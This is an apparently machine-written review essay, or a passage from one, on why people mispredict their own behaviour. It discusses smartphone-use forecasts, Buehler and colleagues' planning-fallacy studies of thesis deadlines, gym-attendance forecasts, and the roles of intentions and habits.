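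The first predictions came in early May 2020, when the coronavirus pandemic had stopped much of normal life. In the first survey, 88% of participants said the pandemic had increased their phone use. If they expected to be out of the house again sooner than they were, they would have predicted too little use for reasons unrelated to temptation. However, the errors were similar for the next three weeks and for later weeks, which counts against this explanation, because people who expected life to return to normal gradually should have been further off about the later weeks.

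The participants also differed from typical Americans. Two thirds had a college degree, compared with 30% of US adults, and their average age was 34. Of the 18,589 people who met the entry requirements, fewer than half agreed to take part. The researchers then dropped nearly half of those who finished the first survey, mostly for failing checks such as one that asked them to promise their best answers. People who pass such checks may predict more carefully than others, which would make predictions look better than they are in the population. The researchers also excluded anyone who already used an app to limit their phone use. Those people may be the most aware of temptation, so excluding them would make predictions look worse.

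The reminder of recent use may explain the small bias, but the experiment can't show whether it does, because every group got the reminder. A control group without one might have been off by 40 minutes on average, or by the same 6 minutes. The 25 students who predicted their phone use each morning also had almost no average bias, but they too saw their logged figures every day.

### Ideal, predicted and actual use

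The model estimates how much people would like to use their phones from what they did when they had limits, but researchers can also ask them. Ruru Hoong did this in a smaller experiment, *Self Control and Smartphone Use* (2021), which compared people's predicted and ideal use with their actual use. Allcott and colleagues call it an important forerunner of their study and say its results also pointed to significant self-control problems.

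Asking people for both their ideal and their predicted phone use lets researchers separate the unwanted use people foresee from the unwanted use they don't. If a man wants to use his phone for two hours, predicts three and uses it for three and a half, he foresees an hour of unwanted use and fails to foresee another half hour. With only his ideal and his log, a researcher could tell that he went an hour and a half over his ideal, but not how much of that he expected.

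Allcott and colleagues also asked participants how much they would ideally use their phones. In the first survey, 42% said they already used their phone the right amount, and the average ideal change across all participants was a 19% reduction. For the 153 minutes a day spent on the six kinds of app, that would be a cut of 29 minutes, close to the 24 minutes that the limits removed. The control group's predictions were only 6 minutes too low, so people expected to use their phones more than they wanted to and were not just stating their wishes.

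### What newer studies could add

A trial planned for spring 2025 could provide the comparison without a reminder. Chen (2025), in *Managing Digital Addiction*, registered a four-week experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, with a target of 1,800 participants, most of them university students. Each week, participants in one group predict their average daily use for the following week. A second group does the same but also uploads screenshots of their actual use and says whether their last prediction was too high or too low. A third group makes no predictions. All three groups submit four weeks of phone records at the end.

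The trial mainly tests whether feedback changes how much people use Douyin, but the same data would also show whether people predict their use more accurately when they have just looked at their log. The comparison won't be perfect, because participants in the first group can check their phone's own usage figures at any time, and those who upload screenshots are also shown their previous error. In the registration, Chen planned the sample expecting only about a third of participants to overestimate their use, based on an earlier study. If most of the rest underestimate it, that would agree with the American control group.

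The third group matters because predicting may change phone use. In the American experiment everyone made predictions, so researchers can't tell from the log what people would have done if nobody had asked. Making a prediction once every three weeks probably has a small effect, but answering a question each time you open an app could have a larger one.

*Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence* reports an experiment with 269 teenagers. Those who had to plan their use whenever they opened a social media app spent 33.8% less time on social media than in the two weeks before. A plan is an intention, so the result doesn't measure the accuracy of predictions. Another group only had to wait briefly before the app opened, and its use fell by 38.0%. The interruption may therefore have mattered more than stating a plan, though both figures are comparisons with the teenagers' own earlier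 use, which could have fallen anyway. Asking people to predict the length of a single Instagram session is likely to shorten it, which makes the accuracy of such predictions hard to measure.

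## Student theses and the planning fallacy

People in the American experiment had just read their recent average when they predicted their phone use. A student predicting when she will hand in her thesis has no such figure, but she can work from her plan for the thesis or from how long past assignments took her.

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US military's research agency, distinguished two kinds of information. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as which chapters are still missing. Distributional information concerns how similar cases turned out, such as how late last year's students were. Psychologists now usually call a forecast based on the details of the case the inside view and a forecast based on similar cases the outside view.

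Kahneman and Tversky argued that the inside view tends to make people predict too short a time. A building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather is good. Each problem is unlikely, but one is enough to cause a delay. Suppose a thesis faces ten independent possible delays, each with a 5% chance of happening. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The student can take the outside view without knowing what will go wrong, because she only has to ask "how long do such projects usually last?"

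Kahneman and Tversky called the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take the planning fallacy. They had little evidence for it, mainly the reputation of scientists and writers for finishing late and an earlier study of engineers who estimated repair times at power stations.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested students for the planning fallacy in five studies. By their definition, a person commits the fallacy when she finishes late after being confident that her project would go to plan, even though she knew that most similar ones had run late. Students seem to know this about their own projects, since those in a classroom survey said they had finished 68% of their past ones later than expected.

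### Thirty-seven theses

Buehler and colleagues phoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were in the last semester of an honours thesis course. They asked each student for three predicted submission dates: a best estimate, a date "if everything went as well as it possibly could", and a date if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded the actual submission dates.

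| | Everything goes well | Best estimate | Everything goes badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 27.4 | 33.9 | 48.6 |
| Actual days | 55.5 | 55.5 | 55.5 |
| Bias (days) | −28.1 | −21.6 | −6.9 |
| Mean absolute error (days) | 28.2 | 22.6 | 23.2 |
| Finished by the date | 10.8% | 29.7% | 48.7% |
| Correlation with actual days | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Students' best estimates of how long they would need to finish their theses averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5. Only 11 of the 37 finished by the date they gave. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later, so the true bias was larger. Even so, estimated and actual times had a correlation of 0.77, so the estimates were a good guide to which students would finish sooner than others.

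A hit rate of 30% doesn't necessarily mean the students predicted badly. They may have given their most likely date, and most drives in the commuting example also took longer than the most likely time. But their worst-case dates suggest that they underestimated how badly things could go. Nearly everyone should finish by a true worst-case date, and fewer than half did.

The worst-case dates in the table had a much smaller bias than the best estimates, and more students met them, but their mean absolute error was no smaller, so the table doesn't show that people should just be more pessimistic. The mean absolute error is the average number of days by which the dates were too early plus the average number by which they were too late, and the bias is the difference between the two. From the published figures, the best estimates were too early by 22.1 days per student and too late by only 0.5.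 The worst-case dates were too early by about 15 days and too late by about 8, so the reduction in one kind of error was offset by the increase in the other.

Asking for pessimism therefore moved the average predicted date back by about 15 days, but only half of that shift reduced underestimation. The other half went to students who then finished well before the date they had given. Buehler and colleagues note that many of the best estimates were within five or ten days of the submission date, while a long tail were far too early. Adding 15 days doesn't help a student who would miss by three, and the students apparently couldn't tell which of them needed the extra time.

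A worst-case date may still be the better one to give to someone who suffers only if the thesis is late, but it's no improvement for someone for whom three weeks early is as bad as three weeks late.

### Confident and late

A thesis is large and unfamiliar, so in their second study Buehler and colleagues turned to ordinary tasks. They asked 104 students to name one school task and one other task, such as writing an essay and repairing a bicycle, they intended to finish in the coming week. The students predicted when they would finish each task and said how certain they were of finishing by then. They reported the actual times from memory, either a week later or by phone at the end of the semester.

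On average, students expected to finish the school tasks in 5.8 days and took 10.7. For the other tasks, they expected 5.0 days and took 9.2. As with the theses, these averages leave out tasks that students never finished.

On average, students were 74% certain of finishing the school task by the predicted time, but only 37% did. For the other task, they were 70% certain and 43% finished on time. These gaps are hard to explain if students were merely giving their most likely date, because then they should have known that they would often miss it. Their confidence weakly predicted whether they would finish on time, with a correlation of 0.29 for the school task and 0.23 for the other.

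This study may overstate the bias, because students picked tasks that they meant to finish within a week, which favours tasks they happened to be too hopeful about. Even people whose forecasts are right on average across all their tasks would look optimistic if only those tasks were counted. The thesis study doesn't have this problem, because every student on the course had to write a thesis.

Somebody else had set a deadline for 62 of the school tasks. The students expected to finish these in 5.9 days, a week before they were due, but took 11.0. Most (81%) still met the deadline, which was 12.9 days away on average. The deadlines correlated at 0.82 with when students finished and at only 0.23 with when they said they would. Somebody who knew only the due date could have made a decent forecast by guessing a day or two before it.

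### Thinking aloud

To find out what people think about when they make these predictions, Buehler and colleagues had 78 other students speak every thought into a tape recorder while predicting when they would finish a school project. The students had chosen projects they planned to complete within two weeks.

The students were 84% certain on average that they would finish by the predicted time, but only 44% did. The bias was much smaller than in the previous study. Those who finished had expected to take 6.0 days and took 7.1. The students in this study stated their deadline before predicting, whereas those in the previous one stated it afterwards. This time the predictions followed the deadlines closely, with a correlation of 0.87. Stating the deadline first may have made the predictions more realistic, but the two studies also differed in other ways.

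Research assistants sorted the recorded thoughts into categories. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about plans for the project, such as "I'll start it Tuesday, get as much done as I can". Another 15% were about the deadline. Only 3% were about problems that might come up, and 7% were about past projects, nearly all of which had gone well.

This fits Kahneman and Tversky's account, but what students said had no detectable relation to how accurate their predictions were. Those who finished on time devoted 12% of their thoughts to the past, compared with 5% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There were too few thoughts about the past for the study to test properly whether such thoughts help.

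### Linking the past to the forecast

In the fourth study, an experiment, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour, with a deadline of one or two weeks, and asked them not to start on the first day. The researchers had secretly programmed the computer to record when each student finished.

A control group predicted when they would finish the tutorial. A second group first reported how far ahead of the deadline they had finished similar assignments, and the researchers asked them to keep this in mind. A third group did the same, but before predicting they also worked out the date on which they would finish if they behaved as usual, and wrote a plausible story, based on their past experience, of how they would come to finish then.

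| | Control | Recalled the past | Recalled and linked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Bias (days) | −1.3 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Mean absolute error (days) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Finished by the date | 29.3% | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Correlation with actual days | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Recalling the past had almost no effect by itself. Linking it to the forecast removed the optimistic bias and raised the share of students who finished by their predicted date from 29% to 60%. The students didn't finish any sooner, so the improvement came from later predictions.

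The absolute error stayed the same, as it did with the worst-case thesis dates. In the control group, predictions were too early by an average of about a day and a half per student and too late by about a quarter of a day. In the group that linked the past to their forecasts, they were too early by about 1.0 day and too late by about 0.9. The correlation was highest in that group, but the difference could have been due to chance.

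It's also doubtful that the students took the outside view. They said they typically finished 1.3 days before a deadline. The deadlines in the experiment averaged about ten and a half days, so a student who relied on her own history would have predicted about nine. On average, the students finished in just under seven. Predictions based on their remembered history would have been about two and a half days too late, a bigger error than the control group's, whose predictions were too early.

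The linking group's average prediction fell between the usual optimistic prediction and the one their history implied. Within the group, students who remembered finishing closer to deadlines did not clearly predict later dates. Buehler and colleagues suggest that the exercise may have taught students the general lesson that something unplanned usually comes up. They also acknowledge that imagining any slower course of events might have worked as well, whether or not students drew on their past. The experiment did not include a group that only imagined a slower course of events.

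### Predicting for someone else

For their last study, Buehler and colleagues recruited 123 observers and gave each the details of one student from the control group, so that three observers judged each student. All observers saw the student's deadline and prediction. One third also read the thoughts she had written while predicting, one third read her account of past assignments, and one third read both.

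The students had predicted that they would take 5.5 days on average, but they took 6.8. The observers predicted 8.5, overestimating by about as much as the students underestimated. The observers' mean absolute error was 2.7 days, compared with the students' 1.8, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. The midpoint of the two average predictions is 7.0 days, close to the actual average, but nobody tested whether combining the forecasts would reduce individual errors.

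When they listed their reasons, 48% of the observers mentioned the student's past, compared with 2% of the students. That supports the idea that people take the outside view more readily for others. But it can't fully explain the observers' caution, because those who had read only the student's optimistic plans still predicted 8.0 days. Of those observers, 59% mentioned possible obstacles, compared with 10% of the students. Being asked to judge somebody else's prediction may have led the observers to look for reasons to doubt it.

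### Do people ignore the past or explain it away?

The lists of thoughts are weaker evidence than they appear that students neglected past experience. In the computer experiment, only 4% of students mentioned the deadline while predicting. Yet those with two weeks predicted 7.9 days and those with one week predicted 3.9, so the deadline clearly affected their predictions. Past experience could also have influenced predictions without appearing on the lists.

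The students who recalled their past provide better evidence. They had just written down that they usually finish close to the deadline, and they still predicted finishing days ahead of it. They remembered their history but either didn't think it applied or didn't know how to apply it.

How much people's past finishing times would improve their predictions depends on how closely the new task resembles the old ones. *Planning Fallacy*, a forum post, summarises a cross-cultural study by Buehler and others in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, which was also when they said they usually finished. Predictions based on their usual finishing time would have been exactly right on average, whereas in the computer experiment, relying on past times would have made the predictions worse.

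People may disregard their past because they have an excuse for each delay. An academic who didn't finish her work last weekend because her in-laws visited can expect to finish it this weekend, since they aren't coming. Roger Buehler similarly writes in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that people overlook earlier projects partly because they feel those projects aren't relevant to the new one.

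Buehler and colleagues looked for such excuses in the think-aloud study. They asked students to explain one occasion when they had finished later than expected and one when a friend had. Independent raters, using 7-point scales, judged the causes students gave for their own delays to be more temporary and more specific to the one project than the causes they gave for the friend's. Students also tended to blame outside circumstances more for their own delays, but that difference wasn't quite statistically significant.

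The comparison is flawed because the students chose which episodes to explain, and they may have picked delays of their own that really were unusual. In the computer experiment everybody explained the same task, and late finishers again gave more temporary and specific reasons than people who finished on time. But people with more disrupted lives may both finish late and be right to blame a one-off event. None of the five studies changed how people explained their past delays, so they can't show whether excuses cause optimistic predictions or only accompany them.

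### Wishful thinking and good impressions

People may also predict an early finish because they want one. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that wishful thinking sometimes plays a part, but said the bias often occurs even when people are penalised for underestimating.

Tax returns allow a comparison between people who have a reason to finish early, because they are waiting for a refund, and people who don't. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, 2008) reproduces the results of one such study from a review by Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie. People who expected a refund typically predicted that they would file 27.6 days before the deadline and filed 15.2 days before it. People who expected no refund predicted 16.9 days and filed 12.9 days before. Those expecting a refund therefore filed about 12 days later than they had predicted, compared with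 4 days for the rest. Refunds weren't assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

An origami experiment by Byram, also in Brunnermeier and colleagues' slides, avoids that problem. Byram offered a random half of 66 people up to $4 for folding quickly and paid the others a flat $3. On average, those offered the speed bonus predicted they would take 6.7 minutes and the others predicted 10.1. Both groups took an average of 9.8 minutes, so the average prediction without the bonus was about right. This is good evidence that wanting to finish quickly can shorten people's predictions, though the students in the computer experiment were too optimistic even without a bonus.

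Brunnermeier and colleagues developed an economic model in which some optimism is good for people because expecting less work is pleasant. For example, a person might have a six-hour task to spread over two days. She knows that the first half takes three hours, but she can persuade herself that the second half will take any amount of time. She divides the work she expects evenly between the two days. The unpleasantness of a day's work is the square of the hours worked, and on the first day she also dreads the hours she expects to work on the second.

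| | Does today | Expects tomorrow | Does tomorrow | Total unpleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the second half takes 3 hours | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 |
| Believes it takes 1 hour | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 + 4 + 16 = 24 |
| Believes it takes no time | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.25 + 2.25 + 20.25 = 24.75 |

In this version of the model, the best belief is that the second half will take one hour. It gives her an easier first day and less to dread, which together outweigh the long second day. Believing that the second half will take no time would make the second day too hard. If she also cares about remembering an easy first day, the best belief is even more optimistic.

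The model explains why speed bonuses would increase the bias, since they make an early finish nicer to look forward to. But Brunnermeier and colleagues tested it against experiments that were already published, which is much easier than predicting new ones. The model also doesn't obviously explain why writing a story based on past assignments should remove the bias.

Some of the other evidence cited in the slides has since weakened. In an experiment by Ariely and Wertenbroch, people with evenly spaced deadlines for three proofreading exercises found more errors and earned more than people with a single deadline at the end. According to *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated this research with adult students at a large American university and found that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on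 performance. The replication tested how well people work under deadlines, so it does not affect the results on predicted finishing times.

Students seem to believe the early dates they give, rather than privately expecting to be late and giving an early date to look organised. In their study of ordinary tasks, Buehler and colleagues told half of the students that the purpose was to check the accuracy of their predictions. This gave students who wanted to impress the researchers a reason to be realistic, but the bias was just as large in that half. The students' high stated confidence is further evidence that they were sincere, unless they exaggerated that as well.

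This doesn't rule out the wish to impress, because both halves still gave their predictions to a researcher. Anonymous predictions are a stronger test, and in at least one later experiment they showed no optimistic bias. Predicting in a group may matter too. The British Psychological Society describes research by Buehler, Messervey and Griffin in which people who estimated times as a group focused more on positives, such as their team-mates' ability. They may have been trying to seem positive to one another, or the discussion may really have made them more hopeful.

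### Do people misremember how long tasks took?

In their 2005 review, Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie proposed instead that people do consult the past but remember tasks as taking less time than they did. If a student's essays take ten hours each but she remembers them as taking eight, she will predict eight for the next one, even if she takes the outside view perfectly. The phone user makes the same kind of error when she underestimates tomorrow's use because she underestimates her current use.

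If faulty memory causes the planning fallacy, people's predictions and memories of how long tasks take should be wrong in the same direction. *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration* (Roy and Christenfeld, 2008) found this for tasks of 1 to 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate the length of tasks under two minutes and underestimate the length of longer ones, both in memory and in prediction.

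We also wouldn't expect people to underestimate tasks they have little memory of. The 2005 review describes pianists who predicted how long they would take to play a piece of about three minutes. With around 4 hours of practice, they overestimated the time by 48%. With 15 hours they overestimated it by 11%, and with 35 hours they underestimated it by 19%. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people are too optimistic because they neglect experience, since the pianists with the least experience were the least optimistic.

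In two experiments reported in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008) told students how long they had taken on an earlier task before they predicted a similar one. The tasks were counting paper in one experiment and writing an essay in the other. In a third experiment, they gave people in places such as fast food restaurants and video arcades the average time that others had taken. Predictions became more accurate in all three. However, the same improvement would occur if people had remembered accurately but ignored their memories, because a figure supplied by a researcher is hard to ignore.

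In *The Planning Fallacy put into Context*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Morrissey (2019) found evidence against the memory account, which holds that people underestimate how long future tasks will take because they remember past tasks as shorter than they were. After tasks they could control, participants underestimated how long future tasks would take, but not how long past ones had taken.

The students in Buehler and colleagues' computer experiment don't fit the memory account either. They predicted they would finish earlier than they did, even though they remembered finishing past assignments about a day before the deadline, which was later than they finished this one. But they were remembering when they had finished, and the memory account concerns how long the work took. Misremembered durations could explain a pianist's error without explaining a late thesis. Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie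 don't claim to have replaced the older account. The title of their reply to two critics, in McKenzie's list of publications, refers to memory bias and "its coexistence with the planning fallacy".

### Short tasks and late finishes

When a task is short, people can overestimate its duration by a large percentage but only a small amount of time. In a study by Burt and Kemp that the 2005 review describes, students overestimated the time to buy a stamp by 174% and the time to fill in a form by 306%. Buying the stamp took only about 40 seconds, so the error was little more than a minute. People tend to answer in whole minutes and can't go below zero, so they can overestimate a 40-second task by far more than they can underestimate it.

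Burt and Kemp also tried somewhat longer tasks. Proofreading a six-page essay, for example, took about 11 minutes, and students overestimated the time by 30%. This result is less convincing because the students knew that the session would last an hour, and 43 of the 50 predicted times that filled the hour. They may have divided up the hour instead of judging each task.

For longer tasks, people usually make the opposite error and underestimate the time needed. In experiments from the same review, people who assembled a computer stand predicted 48 minutes and took 76, and students underestimated an 11-hour programming project by 18%. Regression to the mean could explain part of the pattern, as with light and heavy phone users, if people who are unsure how long a task takes guess a typical time.

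General optimism can't explain the whole pattern, because it should shorten people's time predictions for buying stamps as well as for writing theses. Brunnermeier and colleagues reply that people have little reason to hope for a quick finish when they must stay in the laboratory anyway. That may be true of some experiments, but it isn't true of students running short errands around campus.

Predicting how many hours of work a task needs is also different from predicting when it will be finished. *Backward planning*, a paper on one possible remedy, makes this distinction because people can be too hopeful about the date without underestimating the work. The computer tutorial took about an hour, and students in the control group finished it 1.3 days later than they predicted. Misjudging the tutorial's length could not plausibly explain a delay of more than a day, so they must have misjudged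 when they would get round to it.

The thesis students could have underestimated the work, overestimated how much of each day they would spend on it, or both. A student who correctly expected 100 more hours of work and planned to do five hours a day would predict 20 days. If she then managed only two and a half hours a day, she would need 40. The coordinator recorded the dates on which students submitted but not the hours they worked, so how much each mistake contributed to the 21.6-day bias is unknown.

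## Gym visits, intentions and habits

People forecasting their gym visits only have to predict how often they will go. They don't have to judge how much work is left, as students do when predicting when they will finish a thesis. Gyms record each entry, and most members have had plenty of chances to learn how often they go.

### Paying for visits that never happen

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) used the billing and entry records of 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England over about three years. Members left their cards at the front desk, where an employee swiped them during the workout, so the entry records are probably close to complete.

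At two of the clubs, unlimited visits cost $70 to $85 a month, while a pass for ten visits cost $100. The researchers studied 866 people who started on a monthly contract and paid at least $70 a month on average. In their first six months, they paid an average of $75.26 a month and went 4.36 times a month, which comes to $17.27 a visit. About 80% of them would have saved money with ten-visit passes. Those who joined early in the study spent an average of $1,423 over their whole membership and overpaid by $614.

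At $75 a month, the monthly contract is cheaper than passes only for someone who goes more than 7.5 times. Members' choice of this contract is only indirect evidence that they expected to go that often. Someone who correctly predicts four visits might still choose it because she dislikes paying each time, because a salesperson talked her into it, or because she hopes that visits at no extra charge will get her to go more often.

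For more direct evidence, DellaVigna and Malmendier interviewed 48 people in a California shopping mall. Those who went to a health club expected an average of 9.5 visits in the next month, more than twice the 4.17 in the New England records. The monthly contract is the right choice for someone who goes 9.5 times, so the two findings are consistent. But the forecasts and the visits come from different people, and nobody checked how often the shoppers went.

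The researchers also asked the shoppers to imagine that they expected to visit a gym five times a month, and to choose between a $70 monthly contract and passes at $10 a visit. Thirty chose the passes, but 18 chose the contract, although it would cost them $20 more a month. If more than a third of people would overpay even with a realistic forecast, overpaying alone doesn't show that a member's forecast was wrong.

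Monthly members also paid an average of $187 for the 2.3 full months between their last visit and the end of their contract. Perhaps they kept expecting to go back or to cancel soon, but some may just have forgotten.

### Forecasts from the people in the log

Acland and Levy (2015), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, compared people's forecasts of their gym visits with their actual visits. They recruited 120 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, who said they didn't regularly go to a gym, and analysed data from 111 of them. They offered a random half $100 for going to the campus gym twice a week for four weeks. Just before and just after those four weeks, everyone predicted their visits in five later weeks, and card swipes at the gym recorded their actual visits.

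The predictions made before the paid month were 2.5 to 5.5 times the actual number of visits, and those made after it were still 2 to 4 times the actual number.

Participants also predicted how often they would go if they held a coupon paying between $1 and $7 for each day they went. Most later received one of these coupons as a surprise, so Acland and Levy could check those predictions. The table shows how many visits a week each coupon added, compared with weeks without one.

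| Payment per visit | Predicted extra visits | Actual extra visits |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| $2 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| $3 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| $5 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| $7 | 3.7 | 2.4 |

Participants predicted that one dollar would get them to the gym almost two more days a week. Each kind of coupon went to only a few participants, so the actual attendance figures are rough, but every one is below the prediction.

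Acland and Levy also reported that the paid month gave people a gym habit that they hadn't foreseen. März (2019), in *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”*, showed that Acland and Levy had misreported their statistical estimates, and that the correct ones don't confirm a habit effect. If no habit formed, participants were right not to predict one. The correction doesn't affect the finding that participants overestimated how often they would visit the gym.

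Even experienced gym members can overestimate how often they will go, though inexperience may explain bad forecasts by people who rarely exercise. *Biased Memory and Perceptions of Self-Control* (Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky, 2024) studied members of a university gym in the American Midwest, who had belonged for 1,001 days on average. Members who were not paid to attend predicted that they would go on 41% of the next 28 days (about 11 visits), but they went on 26% (about 7).

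New gym members predict their visits less accurately than established members. *Can Financial Incentives Help People Trying to Establish New Habits?*, a study of 836 people who had just joined a private gym, reports "substantial overconfidence" about visits. According to Quartz's *The surefire way to motivate yourself to go to the gym*, the average new member predicted three visits a week but went twice in the first week and was going once a week after eight weeks. Experience may therefore reduce the error, but the people whose forecasts were furthest off may also be the most likely to quit, which would make the remaining members look like better forecasters even if none of them had improved.

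Faulty memory accounts for part of the long-standing members' error. They recalled going on 32% of the previous 100 days, but the log showed 23%. Just over a third of them were within 5 percentage points of the truth, and 90% of the rest overestimated. Sial and colleagues calculate that members were at least 19 percentage points more likely to remember a day with a visit than a day without one. This is probably because a day without a visit gives people nothing in particular to remember.

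Members who overestimated their past visits more also tended to overestimate their future ones. But members also expected to improve on the past they remembered, since their forecast of 41% was well above even their inflated memory of 32%.

### What people would pay for a bonus

The members' forecasts come from an experiment with 1,248 participants, first described in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019). The experiment also measured people's beliefs about their own self-control, using the amount they would pay for an attendance bonus.

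Suppose a woman expects to go to the gym eight times in four weeks if she gets $2 a visit, and nine times if she gets $3. The higher bonus gives her an extra $8 for the eight visits she would make anyway. She would make the ninth visit only because of the extra dollar, so part of that dollar makes up for the trouble of going. If we count half of it, the higher bonus is worth about $8.50 to her.

If she would pay $11 for the bonus, $2.50 of that is for something other than the money. The bonus would get her to the gym one more time, and she values that incentive because she expects to go less than she would like. Carrera and colleagues call the extra amount the behaviour change premium. On average, members would pay between $1.78 and $3.00 to get themselves to go once more, so they were partly aware of their self-control problem. In the researchers' version of the naivete model, they foresaw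 about a third of it.

The calculation requires both the woman's forecast and her price. Someone who saw only the $11 might conclude that she expected 11 visits. Acland and Levy inferred expected visits from prices in this way, but they also asked for forecasts, and the two measures were similar. For the $5 coupon, participants' prices implied about 4.3 visits a week, and they predicted about 4.7. The participants seem to have put no extra value on being pushed to go.

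Economists often treat choosing to put pressure on oneself as a sign of self-knowledge. Carrera and colleagues gave gym members a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in four weeks. The second offer can never pay more than the first, so anyone who takes it apparently wants the pressure. It was chosen by 49% of members, compared with 64% when the threshold was 8 visits and 32% when it was 16.

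But Carrera and colleagues also offered members $80 on condition that they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27% and 34% took those contracts. It's hard to see why many gym members would pay to exercise less. About half of the people who took a contract for more visits also took one for fewer, and the researchers found no sign that these people had mixed up the two offers or stopped paying attention. They attribute the choices to noise, meaning that people misjudge what an unfamiliar offer is worth to them.

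Random errors distort yes-or-no choices more than they distort prices. Suppose 100 members want no pressure at all, but 30 misjudge the contract and take it. No opposite mistakes can offset these, because refusing is the right choice for everyone, so a researcher would wrongly count 30 people as self-aware. If the same 100 people named a price for a bonus, some would go too high and others too low, and the errors would largely cancel in the average.

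Overconfident people can also seem self-aware when they take a contract, since someone who expects to go 15 times sees little risk in one that requires 12. The experiment supports this. Some members saw a graph of their past visits and were told that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about a day a week. Their forecasts fell, they became willing to pay more for a push to go, and fewer of them took the contracts. The graph alone had no detectable effect on forecasts. The researchers estimate that people who took the contracts for more visits ended up $8 to $19 worse off on average, partly because many missed the threshold and lost the $80.

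### Why forecasts follow intentions

People probably join a gym, or agree to think about next month's visits, when they most want to exercise. In 2006 the psychologists Koehler and Poon proposed that the error begins with this current intention. *On the psychology of self-prediction* (Poon, Koehler and Buehler, 2014) summarises their idea that people judging how likely they are to do something start with how strongly they intend to do it now, and give that intention too much weight.

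In Koehler and Poon's experiments, people's forecasts varied more with the strength of their present intentions than their behaviour did. *Good Intentions, Optimistic Self-Predictions, and Missed Opportunities* (2010) reports that forecasts often hardly change with things that make an intention easier or harder to carry out.

For example, suppose a man watches a film about heart disease on Sunday and decides to get fit. He now predicts many more gym visits, although the feeling may be gone by Thursday. Suppose also that a woman who has wanted to get fit all year learns that a gym is opening next to her office. She barely changes her prediction, because she wants to exercise exactly as much as before, yet she is the one who is likely to go more often. The same paper reports two studies in which people made too little use of aids that would have helped them act on their intentions, apparently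 because they underestimated how much the aids would help.

The Conversation's *The road to failure is paved with good intentions*, an account by researchers in this field, describes an example outside exercise. Shoppers interviewed as they left a hardware store overestimated the chance that they would finish the project they were shopping for within a month. They had just been shopping for it, so their intentions were probably as strong as they would ever be.

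The Berkeley participants' forecasts also fit this account, falling by about 0.7 visits a week between the start of the semester and a month later. The drop was about the same when Acland and Levy compared only predictions made five weeks ahead, so it wasn't just due to the predicted weeks being closer. Early-semester enthusiasm could explain it, though Acland and Levy note that people may instead have learned how little free time they had.

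Forecasts differ from intentions. The Midwestern members also gave a goal for the four weeks, which was on average 12 percentage points above their forecast. The average goal was therefore roughly 53% of days, but members actually visited on 26%. They expected to miss their goal by 12 points and missed it by about 27, so they foresaw a little under half of the shortfall.

People do expect to fall short, and the remaining error in their forecasts doesn't seem to come from neglecting obstacles. Poon and colleagues tested whether people ignore obstacles when they make a forecast, or notice them but underrate their effect. The evidence supported neither explanation. The researchers also tried to beat people's own forecasts with a statistical formula that gave more weight to the obstacles they anticipated, but found no improvement.

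Instead, Poon and colleagues conclude that people acknowledge obstacles but still give their intentions just as much weight. A gym member can agree that late meetings often stop her from exercising and still predict three visits because she wants to go three times. The formula's failure also suggests that the obstacles people can name in advance are a poor guide to who will fall short. The students who predicted aloud seldom mentioned obstacles, but they may have thought of some without saying so.

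### Actions that nobody decides on

Intentions are a good basis for predicting behaviour only if people consult them when the time comes, and often they don't. *Habits in everyday life* (Wood, Quinn and Kashy, 2002) describes habits as actions that people have repeated in stable surroundings until they can start, carry out and finish them with little thought. The surroundings set off the action. For example, a woman who sits down on the sofa with her phone whenever she gets home from work does so without weighing it against going to the gym.

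Wood and colleagues had students report what they were doing and thinking during the day. According to a psychology textbook by Lumen Learning, about 43% of the students' actions were habits, and about 47% of the time their thoughts were on something other than what they were doing. Students were still thinking about what they were doing during about 40% of their habitual actions.

Wood and Neal (2007), in *A new look at habits and the interface between habits and goals*, describe a project in which researchers recorded children's days in a small town in detail. The children often repeated their actions, and here too, what they repeated depended on where they were.

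Habits can conflict with what people want. *Habits in Dual Process Models* describes an experiment by Neal, Wood and others in which people who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much when it was stale as when it was fresh, even though they said they disliked the stale popcorn. If someone had told them beforehand that it would be stale, many would presumably have predicted that they would eat little, though the researchers didn't ask for predictions.

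Intentions should therefore predict occasional actions better than habitual ones. Wood and colleagues cite an earlier review by Ouellette and Wood (1998), which found that people's specific intentions are not good predictors of actions they have often repeated in the same setting. The base rate still predicts habitual actions well. A man who buys coffee at the station every weekday will probably buy one tomorrow, and his past purchases are a much better guide than his plan to give up coffee.

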